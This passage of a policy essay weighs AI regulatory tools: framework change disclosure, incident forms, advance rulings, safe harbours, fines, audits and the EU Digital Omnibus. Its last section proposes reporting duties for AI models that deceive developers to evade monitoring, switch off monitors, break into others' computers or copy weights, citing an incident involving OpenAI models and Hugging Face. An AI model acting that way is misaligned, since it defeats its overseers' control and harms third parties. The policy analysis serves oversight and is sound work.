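Longer explanations wouldn't make companies disclose more of their changes. Across eight revisions, the number of separate changes a company listed predicted how much it disclosed better than the number of words it wrote, though eight cases are too few to establish a firm pattern. Microsoft listed six items for a revision with 21 material changes and left 86% of the changes unidentified on the strict measure. OpenAI listed 12 items for a revision with 42 material changes and left 57% unidentified.

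The duty would also make audits more useful. An auditor who reads only the current framework will accept any unannounced change as the new standard. The EU's AI Office could start comparing versions now, because signatories to the Code must send it each update within five business days.

A developer could still obscure important changes by publishing a marked-up copy with hundreds of trivial edits. The law should therefore require both the marked-up copy and a short list of material changes. It should also require a new version number whenever the text changes. Zhu found nine cases where a company replaced a file without giving it a new version label or web address, and two of those replacements included material changes.

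A harder problem to fix is that requiring developers to announce every promise they weaken gives them another reason to promise less in the first place. This requirement would work better alongside minimum standards that every framework had to meet.

### One incident form for every authority

A developer that can send one form to every authority has fewer deadlines to track and fewer chances to give inconsistent answers. In Belgium, removing clutter from tax reminders improved compliance, at least for a time. Research on overlapping federal agencies suggests that inconsistency costs companies more than duplication. Nobody seems to have tested a shared form for AI incidents, so this evidence is indirect.

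Authorities could agree on the form by adopting the narrowest definition any of them uses, but some would then lose information they need. New York lost its early warning of stolen model weights in roughly this way. A better form would collect everything that any of the authorities needs and let each one ignore what it doesn't need. Developers would take slightly longer to fill it in, but no authority would have to give up information.

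### Help for developers that ask or confess

An advance ruling lets a company ask how a rule applies before acting. Suppose a developer thinks a planned update is too small to need a new transparency report. It describes the update to the regulator, which has ten working days to reply. If the regulator agrees, it can't later fine the developer for relying on that answer, as long as the description was accurate. The regulator then publishes the ruling without the company's name, so other developers can learn from it.

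In theory, letting companies ask the regulator in advance how a rule applies helps with both problems that vague rules create. Cautious companies stop taking pointless precautions, and evasive ones can no longer claim they didn't understand. But companies may not ask. Yehonatan Givati's *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009) found that American taxpayers seldom requested advance rulings, and explained this partly as a strategy to avoid drawing the tax authority's attention to transactions it might otherwise never have examined. Some power plant owners seem to have avoided asking the EPA about repairs for the same reason.

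A regulator could require developers to request a ruling in a few important cases. If a developer wanted to rely on an unclear sentence in its own framework to leave out a safeguard, it would have to request a ruling before release. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to defend its reading of the Preparedness Framework before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, rather than in the report that accompanied the model. But compulsory rulings could delay harmless releases, and an authority as small as the AI Office might not have the staff to give good answers in ten days.

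A safe harbour reduces the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own violation. Under a 1995 policy, the EPA waives most of the penalty when a company finds a violation itself, discloses it quickly and corrects it. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule.

The research on this policy is fairly encouraging. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected or taken action against them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Neither study was an experiment, and the facilities that chose to disclose may have been better managed all along. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found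 that the typical disclosed violation was fairly minor, often involving reporting or record-keeping.

Leniency for companies that report their own violations seems to work best when they expect to be caught, and it may prompt more reports of missing forms than of serious offences. There is also a risk, in Admati and colleagues' model, that a company could commit a profitable violation and then confess. The EPA's right to recover the money saved by a violation is a good safeguard against this. Under a similar rule, a developer that skipped $50 million of testing could avoid the fine by reporting it, but would still owe the $50 million.

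A safe harbour in SB 53 would also have to address liability under other laws. California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, so a discount on SB 53's $1 million fine would have offered the company almost nothing. Immunity from every law would go too far, because it could protect a developer whose models had attacked someone else. A sensible compromise would stop the state from seeking a penalty under any law for a reporting or framework violation that the developer had promptly disclosed, but still let it sue over actual harm.

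### Larger fines and outside checks

A safe harbour has little value unless the ordinary penalty is worth avoiding, and a fine tied to turnover would be. For example, a fine of 1% of turnover would be $200 million for a developer with $20 billion in turnover. That would deter the developer from skipping tests to save $50 million if the chance of detection was above 25%.

The state could also make honesty cheaper than silence. Say it cuts the $200 million fine to $50 million for a developer that reports its violation within days, and adds $600 million for one that hides it. A developer that stays silent risks $800 million, so reporting costs less whenever the chance of discovery is above:

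50 / 800 = 6.25%

Fines could rise further for repeat offenders. Blundell and colleagues' simulations of air pollution enforcement suggest that escalating fines in this way reduces harm even if the total amount fined stays the same. However, the study of American paper mills found that whether regulators imposed a fine mattered much more than how large it was. Raising the maximum fine therefore can't replace actually fining violators. Larger fines would also give developers another reason to promise less.

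Outside checking has the strongest evidence of any measure discussed here, because the Gujarat experiment with independent auditors reduced pollution as well as false reports. California has started to build something similar. Its governor ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The announcement doesn't mention who will pay the auditors, which may matter more than whether they are registered.

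Security is a good subject for audits because an attack either succeeds or fails. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei wants auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to test how well developers protect their model weights. As with any measurement, a developer may concentrate on what the auditor measures. It might build excellent defences against the simulated attacks while neglecting dangers that nobody knows how to score. Auditors can reduce this risk by varying their tests without warning, but they can't remove it.

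### What the EU meant by simpler

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the EU's privacy, cookie, data and AI laws. Supporters expected it to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The AI part has already become law. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

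Most of the argument concerns "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in the safety parts of machines. Legislators delayed the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. They did not change the timetable for the duties on frontier models.

| Change | Does it make the law clearer? | Does it reduce duties? |
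|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk systems | Only if good guidance arrives in time | For now |
| No overlapping rules for machinery | Yes | Yes, by removing duplicates |
| Lighter duties for smaller organisations | Perhaps for them, though someone has to decide who qualifies | Yes |
| Ban on apps that create fake nude images | No | No, it adds one |

The European Parliament presents the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the Act's main provisions. This is somewhat reasonable, because the technical standards that companies need to apply the high-risk rules were running late, and a company that has to comply before they exist can only guess at what is enough. Removing a second set of rules for the same machine also makes compliance simpler, since it removes a source of contradictions for the manufacturer with little loss of protection for the public.

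*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and argues that the EU has only gained time. A duty that was hard to understand in August 2026 will be just as hard in December 2027 unless somebody explains or rewrites it.

Raposo is right about the wording. Postponing a rule doesn't improve it on any of Diver's three tests, and only the machinery change in the table clearly makes the law easier to apply. The Parliament's argument depends on whether officials use the extra time to publish usable standards. If they do, the delay will have prevented much confused or merely formal compliance. If they don't, companies will face the same uncertainty later and may reasonably expect another postponement.

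The political reaction fits a package that both clarified rules and reduced duties. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. A legislature could avoid some of this criticism by proposing clarifications and reductions separately, since people who oppose weaker protection may still support clearer rules.

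The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that in October the member states agreed their position on simplifying the data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. A simpler procedure for reporting cyberattacks could make the law easier to follow without removing protection, but only if companies still have to report the same events.

### Rewriting the duty to report incidents during testing

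Frontier AI developers have a similar problem with incidents inside their own laboratories. Put in plain terms, the part of California's law that comes closest to covering them reads roughly like this:

> Report it within 15 days if a model deceives you to get round your controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. You need not report it if it happened in a test designed to bring out this behaviour.

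As the Hugging Face incident showed, each of these conditions gives a reluctant company a way out. A replacement could depend on events that leave a trace:

> Report within 72 hours of learning that:
>
> 1. a model got into someone else's computer or account without the owner's permission;
> 2. a model stopped or avoided monitoring and left a gap in the record of what it did, unless you had approved this in writing beforehand; or
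> 3. a person or a model copied model weights without your permission.
>
> This applies during training, testing and internal use, whatever the purpose of the test. In each quarterly summary, give the number of other times a model got past one of your controls without written approval, describe the main kinds, and say so if there were none.

The deadline matches the one in New York and Illinois, so a developer could send the same report to all three states. The two wordings lead to different results:

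| Event | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Models escape a hacking test and break into another company | Open to dispute | Report within 72 hours |
| Hackers steal model weights, and nobody is hurt | No report under this clause or any other | Report within 72 hours |
| An agent switches off monitoring during ordinary work, leaving a gap in the logs | Report only if it deceived the developer and materially increased the risk | Report within 72 hours |
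| An agent uses a forbidden tool, but the logs record everything | Usually no report | Count it in the next summary |
| A model switches off a monitor in a test that allowed it to try | No report | No report |

Under the new wording, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face without first deciding whether its models had been deceptive. The state would also have received regular figures on how often OpenAI lost control of its agents. The state might have been able to intervene before the attack, but only if OpenAI had noticed the earlier incidents and state officials had read the figures.

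The written approval could become a loophole, because a developer might approve in advance anything its models do in a test. That approval wouldn't protect the developer if a model entered someone else's computer, since only the owner can permit that. For monitoring inside the company, the law could require the approval to name the specific control and test.

Getting too many trivial reports is a more serious risk. Banks have to report suspicious transactions and can face heavy fines if they miss one. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts shows that fines set too high lead banks to report transactions that are barely suspicious. The important reports become harder to find, so the authorities can end up with less information. Takáts suggests lower fines and a small charge for each report.

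Large developers could easily flood the state with reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and get past some control in one of every 100,000. That makes 10 incidents a day, or about 900 a quarter. If every incident needed a separate report, five such developers would send the state 4,500 a quarter. If only incidents involving someone else's computer, a gap in the logs or copied weights needed one, and these were 1% of the total, the state would receive 45 urgent reports and five summaries, which a small team could read properly.

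The new wording also depends less on suspicion than the banking rules do. A bank has to guess whether a customer is laundering money, whereas a developer can usually tell whether its logs have a gap. Some gaps will come from ordinary computer faults, and a developer may report them because it can't rule out that a model was responsible. Officials should probably accept these extra reports, since they would want to know about any gap that nobody can explain.

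A harder problem is that the reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of an event, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. The new wording would not have helped OpenAI notice the July attack sooner. Requiring developers to report anything they "should have known" would bring back the argument about what a reasonable company would have noticed. It would be better for an outside auditor to test the monitoring by secretly running an agent that breaks a rule and seeing whether anyone at the company notices.

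A developer might also run fewer dangerous tests to avoid reporting them, and then learn less about its models. The state could reduce that temptation by keeping the reports confidential and applying the safe harbour to them. Losing some tests may still be worth accepting if the developer can't contain them.

Legislators could test both wordings before choosing one. They could write short descriptions of 30 incidents, some real and some invented, and ask compliance staff, engineers and state officials to decide separately which ones a developer must report. If people working from the same text often disagreed, the drafters would know which words to change. The exercise would take a few days and would show whether the new triggers are as factual as they look.
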